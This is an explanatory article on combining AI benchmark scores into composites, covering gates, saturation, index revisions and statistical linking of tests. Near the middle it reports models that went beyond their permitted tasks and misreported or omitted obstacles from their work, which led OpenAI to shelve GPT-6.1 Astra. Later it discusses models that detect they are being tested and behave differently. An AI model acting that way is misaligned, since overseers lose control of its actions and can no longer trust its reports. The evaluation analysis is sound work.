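| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27 | 57 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this sum can make a system look general even if it fails completely at something essential. GPT-5, for example, gets 57 although it can't store new information at all. Fourati calculates power means from p = −1 to p = 1 and scores a system by the average height of the resulting curve, called the area under the curve (AUC).

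| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, where the current version of *A Definition of AGI* has 57.)

A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, but the middle column shows 16 because Fourati replaces any zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶ of full marks. With that floor, the current ability scores give a geometric mean of 15. A floor of one thousandth would give 31, and a floor of one billionth would give 8, even though GPT-5's score for memory storage is zero in all three cases. Fourati calls the floor a minimal detectable competence, but no test of memory storage could detect one part in a million.

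The AUC is less sensitive to the floor. If zeros stay zeros, GPT-5's AUC is still about 22. The AUC depends much more on the range of p, because a model with a zero gets nothing from −1 to 0, which is half the range. Averaging over 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 43.

Fourati argues that the lower figure agrees better with hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, close to 24, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to 7. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models and because the percentage on a reasoning test depends on how hard the questions are, so a test with easier puzzles would have agreed better with 57.

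The stronger argument is about how far one ability can make up for another. Fourati points to studies in which limits on people's working memory or processing speed constrained their reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI developers use very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. These workarounds help, so some compensation is real, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also concede that a simple sum can hide such failures. Their example is a system that scores 90 but has no memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. Its AUC would be about 36 if the memory storage score is kept at zero.

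All power means give 100 to a system that scores 100 on every ability, so the two papers share a definition of AGI but measure the distance to it differently. The two measures also give developers different incentives. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30% of the maximum adds 3 points to the sum but lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 54. If memory is the bottleneck, the geometric mean is the better guide for a developer, but the memory storage score of 0 in the table is more informative about GPT-5 than either composite.

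The same dispute applies within each ability score, which is a weighted sum of narrower skills. When Fourati takes weighted geometric means of those skills instead, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%. Its auditory processing score drops from 60% to almost zero, because it scored zero on skills such as recognising rhythms. The more finely a builder divides an ability, the more likely a zero becomes, so the result of a non-compensatory rule depends heavily on how the builder divides it.

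Fourati also applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and the results show how sensitive a geometric mean is to scores near zero. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 against 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, 39.7 against 42.3. The reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, they scored 1.0 and 1.6 respectively, and this 0.6-point gap affects the geometric mean as much as a gap between 50 and 80 would.

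### Treating modules as voters

A builder who doubts that the modules share a meaningful scale can combine just the models' rankings on each module. Each module is then like a voter and each model like a candidate, so choosing the rule becomes a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes a set of such rules as an alternative to the mean. The rules can handle missing scores, and the paper recommends choosing one to suit the ranking's purpose.

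On each module, the Borda count gives a model one point for every other model it beats. Dividing a model's total by the maximum possible gives the mean win rate from the section on scales, so the two rules rank models identically and are equally sensitive to near-copies of a model.

Condorcet methods compare the models two at a time, and the model that wins on more modules wins the pair. Near-copies of C can't affect the comparison between A and C, because it depends only on those two. A beats B by three modules to one. A and C tie at two modules each, and so do B and C. If the votes are weighted, C beats both A and B once Honesty has more than 25% of the weight. The weighted average doesn't put C first until Honesty reaches a third of the weight.

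Pairwise contests can also produce a cycle. Suppose three models rank X, Y, Z on one module, Y, Z, X on a second, and Z, X, Y on a third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two modules to one. This rule gives no best model, so the builder needs a further rule to break the cycle.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions: if all voters rank X above Y, X is above Y in the overall ranking; the order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter always decides the result. The Borda count breaks the second condition. Pairwise majority meets all three but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking.

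The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, but benchmarks usually supply scores. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, makes this point and recommends using the raw data. A plain average of percentages gives a consistent ranking, and adding a third model can't change the order of the first two. But having scores isn't enough, as the reordering under min-max scaling showed. The economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds for scores if the unit and the zero of each voter's scale are arbitrary. A composite avoids that result only because its builder has decided how many points on one module equal a point on another, and the theorem can't be used to judge whether that decision was right.

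Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule must work for every possible set of rankings, but real benchmark results may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions about the structure of the results, pairwise majority is more attractive for benchmarking than mean win rate. A cycle among three models can't occur if no module has ties and one of the models never comes first, never comes second or never comes last on any module. This classic condition is easy to check. In the invented example, B never comes first, so there is no cycle, although the four modules leave some pairs of models tied.

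Voting rules ignore the size of differences, so A would get the same votes with 0 on Honesty as with 30. A builder can use them to check whether a ranking depends on the scales, but they offer no protection against a disastrous score.

### Minimum scores and gates

Ranking by the minimum offers that protection, but it discards most of the data. B's composite is its 58 on Long tasks, and its Knowledge score could fall from 96 to 58 without changing that composite. Fourati rejects the pure minimum partly because the score moves only when the weakest ability improves.

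The lowest module score is also noisy. With 200 questions per module, the standard error of B's 58 is 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 for B's plain average. The lowest score is also biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. If a model would score 70 on every module in the long run, the lowest of four modules will average about 67 and the lowest of twelve about 65. Adding modules therefore tends to lower a model's score even if the model is equally good at all of them.

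A gate sets a minimum score for one module and still lets high scores on the others offset low ones. A gate of 50 on Honesty excludes A, and B then comes first on the plain average. Any gate above 30 and up to 70 gives the same result, because it excludes only A. A gate between 70 and 76 would leave only C.

The usual objection to a gate is that one point can decide the result. With a gate of 70, B passes with exactly 140 correct answers out of 200, and one more mistake would have excluded it. Chance has a large effect near the threshold. A model that would score 73 in the long run fails this gate about 15% of the time, and one that would score 67 passes about 20% of the time. If the weaker model's developer can try five times with fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once is 68%.

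More questions near the threshold reduce the problem. A builder can also decide in advance which error is worse. If letting a dishonest model through is worse, the builder can require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the gate. With 200 questions and a one-sided 95% interval, a model then needs a score of 56 to pass a gate of 50. B and C score well above 56, and A scores well below it.

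A second weakness of a gate is that it gives developers no incentive to improve a model beyond the threshold. If Honesty is used only as a gate at 50, raising a model's score above 50 doesn't change its composite. Counting Honesty in the average as well preserves some incentive.

### Gates inside a test

Several tests in the Intelligence Index have gates within single tasks. In AutomationBench-AA, for example, a model gets zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that is true at the start and has to stay true. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis scores the task by the percentage of objectives completed, where an objective is something the model has to make true.

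FrontierCode follows the practice of software maintainers, who refuse a contribution with a serious defect however good the rest is. Cognition, the company behind the test, calls such defects blockers in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution with no blockers gets a weighted quality score, and any other solution gets 0. The rule can also cover the model's conduct. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a run 0 if the model consulted internet sources that contain the solution.

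GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, is stricter still, because an answer has to meet every criterion. It has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 51% of such tasks. At 98%, it passes 77%. An all-pass rule turns a 3-point difference into a 26-point one. This helps separate good models, but it also magnifies the effect of any mistakes by the grader.

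These gates prevent compensation within a task, but the weighted average still allows it between tasks and between tests. Suppose a model completes every objective in AutomationBench-AA but breaks a guardrail in one task out of five. It scores 80 on the module, which has a weight of 5%, so it loses one point on the index. A gain of 6.7 points on FrontierCode would make up for that. Anyone who considers broken guardrails disqualifying has to check the module's score separately or set a gate on it.

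### Gates on releases

Developers' safety frameworks set a separate threshold for each danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released on 17 November, separately assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that both models reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Only the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High for self-improvement, according to passages from the card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

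With these thresholds, unlike a gate on honesty, a high score signals danger. Crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, which may or may not rule out a release. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening its default restrictions, and Infobae reports that the company admits the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

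In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision looks like a gate on dispositions, because the model's gain in persistence did not make up for its failure to stay within scope or its failure to report its actions accurately. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and in some tests it misreported its own actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done.

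OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the new model's card, its results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but both GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. Jain's statement gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2 cleared the same one. They could check if the gate had a published test and threshold.

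## What to do when one module reaches its ceiling

In the invented example, the three models score 97, 96 and 99 on Knowledge, so the module adds between 24 and 24.75 points to each plain average, out of a possible 25. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch near a module's maximum and no longer show real differences between models.

### What a ceiling does to the total

Model B has the most left to gain on Knowledge, but that gain would add only one point to its total. If B's developer trained a successor that knew far more than any of the three models, the extra knowledge would barely raise the total.

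A ceiling also distorts the trend over time. Suppose developers halve the failure rate on every module each year, starting from 50%. The best total then rises from 50 to 75, 87.5 and 93.75. The yearly gain shrinks from 25 points to about 6, so someone looking at the chart would think progress was slowing, even though developers remove half of the remaining failures every year.

The true ceiling can be lower than 100 because tests contain mistakes. If 2% of the 200 Knowledge questions had wrong answer keys, a model that was always right would score 98. C's 99 would then mean it had matched a wrong key on at least two questions, through luck or because it had seen the answers in training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct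 solutions.

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. When Artificial Analysis added the physics test CritPt to its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the best model scored 11.5%, according to VentureBeat. That is about eight of 71 problems, so the test could barely distinguish between weaker models. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is chance level instead of zero. Floor effects tend to disappear as models improve, whereas ceiling effects get worse.

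### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, a benchmark has stagnated if the top five models all score 12%, but a new kind of model may make it useful again.

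Their saturation index takes the k highest scores on a benchmark, with k = 5 by default. If s₁ is the best of these scores and sₖ the lowest, written as fractions, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + sₖ(1 − sₖ)) / m)

where m is an effective number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues set m = n^α, where n is the real number of questions and α is 0.5 by default, so m is the square root of n. The next step expresses the gap in standard errors:

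R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE

The index is then

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index equals 1 when the top scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of 0.9 or more as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything smaller as very low.

For the Knowledge module, s₁ is 0.99 and sₖ is 0.96. There are only three models, so k = 3. The result depends almost entirely on α.

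| α | Effective number of questions | R | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 14 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| 1 (full question count) | 200 | 1.93 | 0.02 | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full count the largest would almost never look saturated. But the default exaggerates the noise on long tests, treating 10,000 questions as 100 and so making the standard error ten times too large. A gap of five real standard errors, far more than chance would produce, then gives an index of 0.78 and the label "high".

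Using the full count causes the opposite problem. The index compares the best and worst of five models, whose scores will differ by chance even if the models are equally good. The typical gap between equally good models is about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.07, so a test on which the top five are equal would usually count as having low saturation. The labels were made for the default setting and don't apply to the others.

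When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the order of their benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Reducing k from 5 to 3 gave the same correlation, and 48.3% kept their label. The researchers report that most changes were between neighbouring labels. The index is therefore a reasonable way to choose which of many tests to look at first, but a poor basis for declaring a particular module finished.

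The index also has no term for how close the scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models between 12% and 13% can get as high a value as five models between 98% and 99%. A builder has to check separately how high the scores are.

To judge a single module, it is better to compare two models question by question. B missed eight Knowledge questions and C missed two. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better, and if the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those questions. If both of C's misses are among B's eight, six questions remain and C won all of them. By chance, one model or the other would win all six about 3% of the time. If there is no overlap, C won eight and lost two, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance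 about 11% of the time. Knowledge may therefore still separate C from B, though only just. It cannot separate A from B, whose scores differ by two questions.

### Which tests saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. Of these, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The "nearly half" figure refers to the 29 benchmarks at the default α, and it would change with α.

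High or very high saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks older than 60 months (54.5%) than among those released in the past 24 months (42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the features together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. However, the effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error. If the same three Knowledge scores came from 3,200 questions instead of 200, the default index would be 0.35 instead of 0.77, with no change in the models or the difficulty of the test.

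Several features that people expect to protect a test from saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and questions generated from templates did no worse than others. Multilingual tests looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. The most encouraging result for test builders is that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although the groups differed in age overall.

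Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. The comparison included only four private tests and 56 public ones, so it could have missed a large effect. Keeping a test private can help prevent inflated scores, but a sufficiently capable model can still reach 100.

Adding questions helps only if they are hard enough. If the builder added 200 questions that all three models answer correctly, their Knowledge scores would rise to between 98 and 99.5, and R at the full question count would stay at about 1.9.

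### Keeping, down-weighting or removing the module

The table shows what five remedies do to the invented example. The harder Knowledge test in the last row also has 200 questions, and A, B and C score 45, 52 and 40 on it.

| Remedy (invented) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Knowledge at 25% | 73.75 | 72.5 | 71.75 | A, B, C |
| Cut Knowledge to 10%, the others get 30% each | 69.1 | 67.8 | 66.3 | A, B, C |
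| Remove Knowledge | 66 | 64.7 | 62.7 | A, B, C |
| Stretch the scale (logit average) | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.56 | C, A, B |
| Replace Knowledge with a harder test | 60.75 | 61.5 | 57 | B, A, C |

Keeping the module is the right choice when its questions match the work that users need done. A user with similar questions will get a wrong answer 1 to 4% of the time from any of the three models, so the module should add almost the same amount to each model's composite score. Akhtar and colleagues likewise point out that a ceiling on a valid test can simply mean that models have mastered the task. The drawback is that a quarter of the total no longer helps anyone choose between the best models, and progress beyond the test doesn't raise the score.

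Cutting Knowledge's weight frees some of its quarter of the composite for other modules. A's lead over B hardly changes, going from 1.25 points to 1.3, because Knowledge contributed so little to it. But all three totals fall by about 5 points, so old and new totals are no longer comparable. A builder who lowers the weight a little every few months breaks the comparison each time.

Removing the module is simple and saves the cost of running the test, but a module that can't separate the best models may still separate weaker ones. For example, a small model might match C on everything except Knowledge, where it scores 40. Without the Knowledge module, its total would be the same as C's. Removal therefore does more harm to a leaderboard that includes many small models than to a shortlist of the leading ones. The builder can limit the harm by continuing to run the test outside the composite,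 which also shows whether a later model gets worse at it.

### Stretching the scale

Instead of changing the test, a builder can spread out the scores near the top. The usual way is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of passing:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the pass rate as a fraction. Near the top of the scale, each halving of the failure rate adds about 0.7. Going from 96 to 98% counts as much as going from 98 to 99%, which corrects the flattening described above.

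The drawback of averaging logits is that a few questions can have too much influence. One point at 99% counts 25 times as much as one point at 50%. In the invented example, C's logit average of 1.56 puts it ahead of A, at 1.50, because C missed only two Knowledge questions. One more miss would have lowered C's average to 1.46 and put A first, and two more would have lowered it to 1.38.

Sampling error alone could produce that difference. The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.71 for C's Knowledge score. Averaging divides this by four, so the Knowledge score contributes 0.18 to the uncertainty of C's average, about three times C's lead over A. Like min-max scaling, the logit magnifies the noise along with the gaps.

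A perfect score has an infinite logit. Builders avoid this by adding a small number to the counts of right and wrong answers, but the number is arbitrary. For 200 correct answers out of 200, adding one half to each count gives a logit of 5.99, and adding 1 gives 5.30. If C had a perfect score, choosing 1 instead of one half would lower its average by about 0.17. Errors in the answer key do even more harm than with percentages, because they affect the last few questions, on which the result depends.

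A logit average therefore works best on long tests with carefully checked answers, where the best models still miss dozens of questions. Once the best models miss only two questions in a module, stretching the top of the scale can't recover differences that the questions didn't measure.

### Replacing the module with a harder test

A harder test is the only remedy so far that produces new information about the best models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis measured 49.0% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for Sol on its harder successor, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

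The tie may have hidden a real difference, but the new result doesn't prove it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, down from 89, so the standard error of the 9-point gap is about 8.6 points if the two models' errors are independent. Artificial Analysis also changed the software models use to work in the terminal, which may suit one model better than the other. Hard tasks take a lot of effort to write and check, so harder tests are often shorter and noisier.

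A harder test may also measure something different. In the invented example, the old Knowledge test ranks the models C, A, B and the new one ranks them B, A, C. B's 12-point lead over C on the new test is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The old test might cover textbook facts and the new one obscure facts. Before switching, the builder should give both tests to older and weaker models, whose scores on the old test still vary. If both tests rank those models in the same order, the new test probably extends the old one. If they don't, switching changes what the module measures as well as how difficult it is.

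Even with a good replacement module, new totals can't be compared directly with old ones. In the invented example, the totals of A, B and C fall by 13, 11 and 14.75 points although none of the models has changed. Suppose a new model, E, then scores 63. A reader who remembers A's old total of 73.75 will think E is much worse than A, when E beats A's new total of 60.75.

The builder can re-base the new totals, which means shifting them so that they continue from the old level. This keeps the average level steady but doesn't make individual totals comparable, because the three models fell by different amounts. Adding the average fall of 12.9 points puts E's old-scale total at about 76, but adding B's fall would put it at 74, and adding C's would put it at 77.75.

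The builder therefore needs to run the old and new tests on the same models for an overlap period and publish both totals. The overlap should include every model that people still compare with new ones, and the builder has to arrange it before developers withdraw the older models. The shared results also allow a more careful statistical link between the tests, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

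Running the old and new tests side by side has fewer drawbacks if the builder starts before the old test is useless. The blog datamager proposes keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best current models, letting no test account for more than 40% of the measurement, and replacing any test that is likely to saturate within six months. These numbers are one blogger's suggestion, but planning ahead gives the builder a period when both tests can separate the same models. If the builder waits until every model scores 99 on the old test, the overlap provides almost no information about how the two scales relate.

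### How the Artificial Analysis index changed

The Intelligence Index has gone through this process several times. The table follows the version history that Artificial Analysis publishes.

| Version | Start | Tests removed | Tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | None | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
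| 4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) |
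| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | None | None (new grading for CritPt v2) |

None of the ten tests in version 3.0 of the index remained in version 5.0, less than 14 months later, although version 5.0 includes successors to Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

VentureBeat reported that saturation was the main reason for the overhaul in January. The top score fell from 73 on the old version to 50 on version 4.0, which left room for later models to improve. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 64.9, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

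Days later, version 4.1 lowered the score from 65 to 60. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, though the company said it would keep running the test on new releases. It replaced the two tool-use tests with harder versions that separate those models better. It also gave tool use more weight, so nobody can tell from the two totals how much of the fall came from harder tests and how much from the new weights.

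In September, Artificial Analysis removed the science test GPQA Diamond from its index because models had saturated it. The company said it had held back changes to keep the index stable while developers were launching major models, but that models were now improving too fast to wait. Version 4.3 followed the same month. Fable 5 scored 50 on it, 15 points less than in June. Opus 5 went from 61 on version 4.1 to 51, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 47. The ranking of these three stayed the same, but the gap between Opus 5 and Sol grew from 2 points to 4.

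Not every removal was due to a ceiling. Artificial Analysis dropped Humanity's Last Exam in version 5.0, although the best scores reported for it that summer were about 53%. The company had been moving weight to tests with private questions or answers, to make the index harder for developers to game. Their share rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% and then 45% in September, and to 60% in version 5.0, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. IT之家 also reports that the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5.0. It attributes the wider gap largely to the loss of public questions, for which developers could have optimised their models. But the new tests were also harder and more focused on long practical tasks, so readers can't tell from the totals which change mattered more.

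Minor updates can also change total scores. Version 4.1.1, released in August, kept the same tests but used newer models as graders and a corrected version of τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis reported largely unchanged rankings and slightly higher scores. Opus 5's score rose from 61 at its July release to 63. This gain probably came from the grading, and it is as large as the gap between the first and third models on version 4.1.

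Few older models had scores from both versions. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language-model designs, records the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately and warns that differences between them may reflect changes in the tests. On 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a version 5.0 total. Globaia, a website that had used the index to chart progress since 2023, stopped in November because version 5 covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now offers a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

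The frequent changes probably helped buyers more than they hurt them, because the index could still distinguish between the models on sale. But the raw series would have misled someone studying the pace of progress, because the best total fell from 73 to 50 while models were getting better.

### Looking at how models reach the right answer

A saturated test may still contain information that its scores leave out. Two models can both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several failed attempts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder problems. It used transcripts of the models' reasoning, messages and tool use.

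The study simulated saturation with past results. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for predicting the next. A problem counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to saturated problems, so a model's pass rate could not inform the predictions. The study then compared the predictions with each new model's ability on the remaining problems, which it estimated with item response theory.

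The most accurate method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and picks the one that shows more capability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, but in units of ability the typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 to 0.5. Three other methods, including scoring transcripts one at a time, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01 and were not significantly better than the baseline overall.

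The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. A prediction that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four subject areas, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The most serious failure came with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models from early 2025, the squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The method had learned what good transcripts look like for one kind of model, and this didn't transfer to the next kind. The method also failed to beat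 the baseline in three other periods in mathematics and science.

Developers of closed models often hide their models' reasoning, which makes the method harder to use. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. In coding, however, pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline on all six closed models the study tested.

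These results don't justify replacing the Knowledge scores with a judge's estimates, especially because the method is least reliable when a new kind of model appears, which is when a builder most wants to know how good the model is. Pairwise judging can still serve as a warning. If judges consistently prefer one of two models that are tied at 99, the builder has a reason to pay for a harder test.

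### A perfect score on a disposition module

A perfect score is weaker evidence on a disposition module, such as Honesty under pressure, than on a capability module. A model that answers 200 hard questions correctly must be able to answer questions of that kind. But the builder of a disposition module wants to know how the model behaves outside the test, and a perfect score may only mean that the test put too little pressure on it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere.

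Even if the test is realistic, 200 questions can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails a share f of the time, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that is compatible with a perfect record at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 200 trials could still fail about 1.5% of the time, which would mean 15,000 failures in a million similar conversations. To lower that limit to one failure in 1,000, the builder would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The limit is higher if the trials resemble one another. If a builder made 200 questions by rewording 20 situations, the evidence may be closer to 20 trials, and a perfect record on 20 trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%.

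More trials don't help if the model detects that it is being tested, since it will detect this in the new ones too. The builder can make the situations more realistic, remove cues such as unnaturally tidy instructions, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The builder can also check records of real use, where privacy rules allow it.

Making a disposition test harder usually means adding pressure. For example, the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis announced in December 2026 combines four public evaluations with a test of whether models' refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. A builder could make the Honesty under pressure module harder by having the user push for longer or offer a plausible reason to lie. The scores will fall, and the new totals will need the same overlap period as after any other replacement.

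The builder should also keep the old, easier test as a pass/fail requirement. It doesn't affect the ranking as long as every model passes, but it excludes a new version whose score drops from 100 to 60. Dropping a saturated coding test entirely is fairly safe, because developers have many other reasons to keep their models good at coding. But they may have less reason to preserve honesty once nobody measures it, and a later round of training could damage it without anyone noticing.

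## Linking tests statistically so that saturated ones can be replaced

Replacing the Knowledge test in the invented example lowered the three totals by different amounts, so no single correction could convert the new totals to the old scale. Statistical linking instead uses item response theory to put the tests' difficulty and the models' capability on one scale, so a builder can compare models that were never run on the same test.

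Test makers developed the theory to compare students who had sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original version of the index.

### One curve per benchmark

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

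A benchmark's slope is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Much of the difference in slope comes from how widely the difficulty of each benchmark's tasks varies. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure capability precisely within a narrow range, and that making their difficulty much more varied widens the range but adds noise at each level.

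Item response theory usually works with answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark because many benchmarks have no public question-level results.

### Linking two tests through a shared model

In a small invented case, three models called Early, Middle and Late take an old test, a new test or both.

| Model (invented) | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
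| Early | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| Late | not taken | 60% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the builder sets the old test's difficulty to 100. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + logit(s)/α, where s is the score as a fraction. The rest follows in steps:

- Early scored 50% on the old test, so its capability is 100.
- Middle scored 90% on the old test. The logit of 0.9 is 2.2, which puts Middle 22 points above the test, at 122.
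- Middle scored only 20% on the new test. The logit of 0.2 is −1.4, so the new test's difficulty is 14 points above Middle, at 136.
- Late scored 60% on the new test, which puts it 4 points above that test, at 140.

Late is therefore 40 points ahead of Early, although they have no test in common. The formula also fills the gaps in the table, with expected scores of about 98% for Late on the old test and about 3% for Early on the new one.

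The position of everything above Middle depends on Middle's two scores. If Middle had scored 95% on the old test instead of 90%, then Middle, the new test and Late would all move up by 7.5 points. With 200 independent questions per test, the standard error of the 40-point gap is about 3.6 points. If ten models like Middle had taken both tests, and their errors were independent, the standard error would fall to about 2.2 points.

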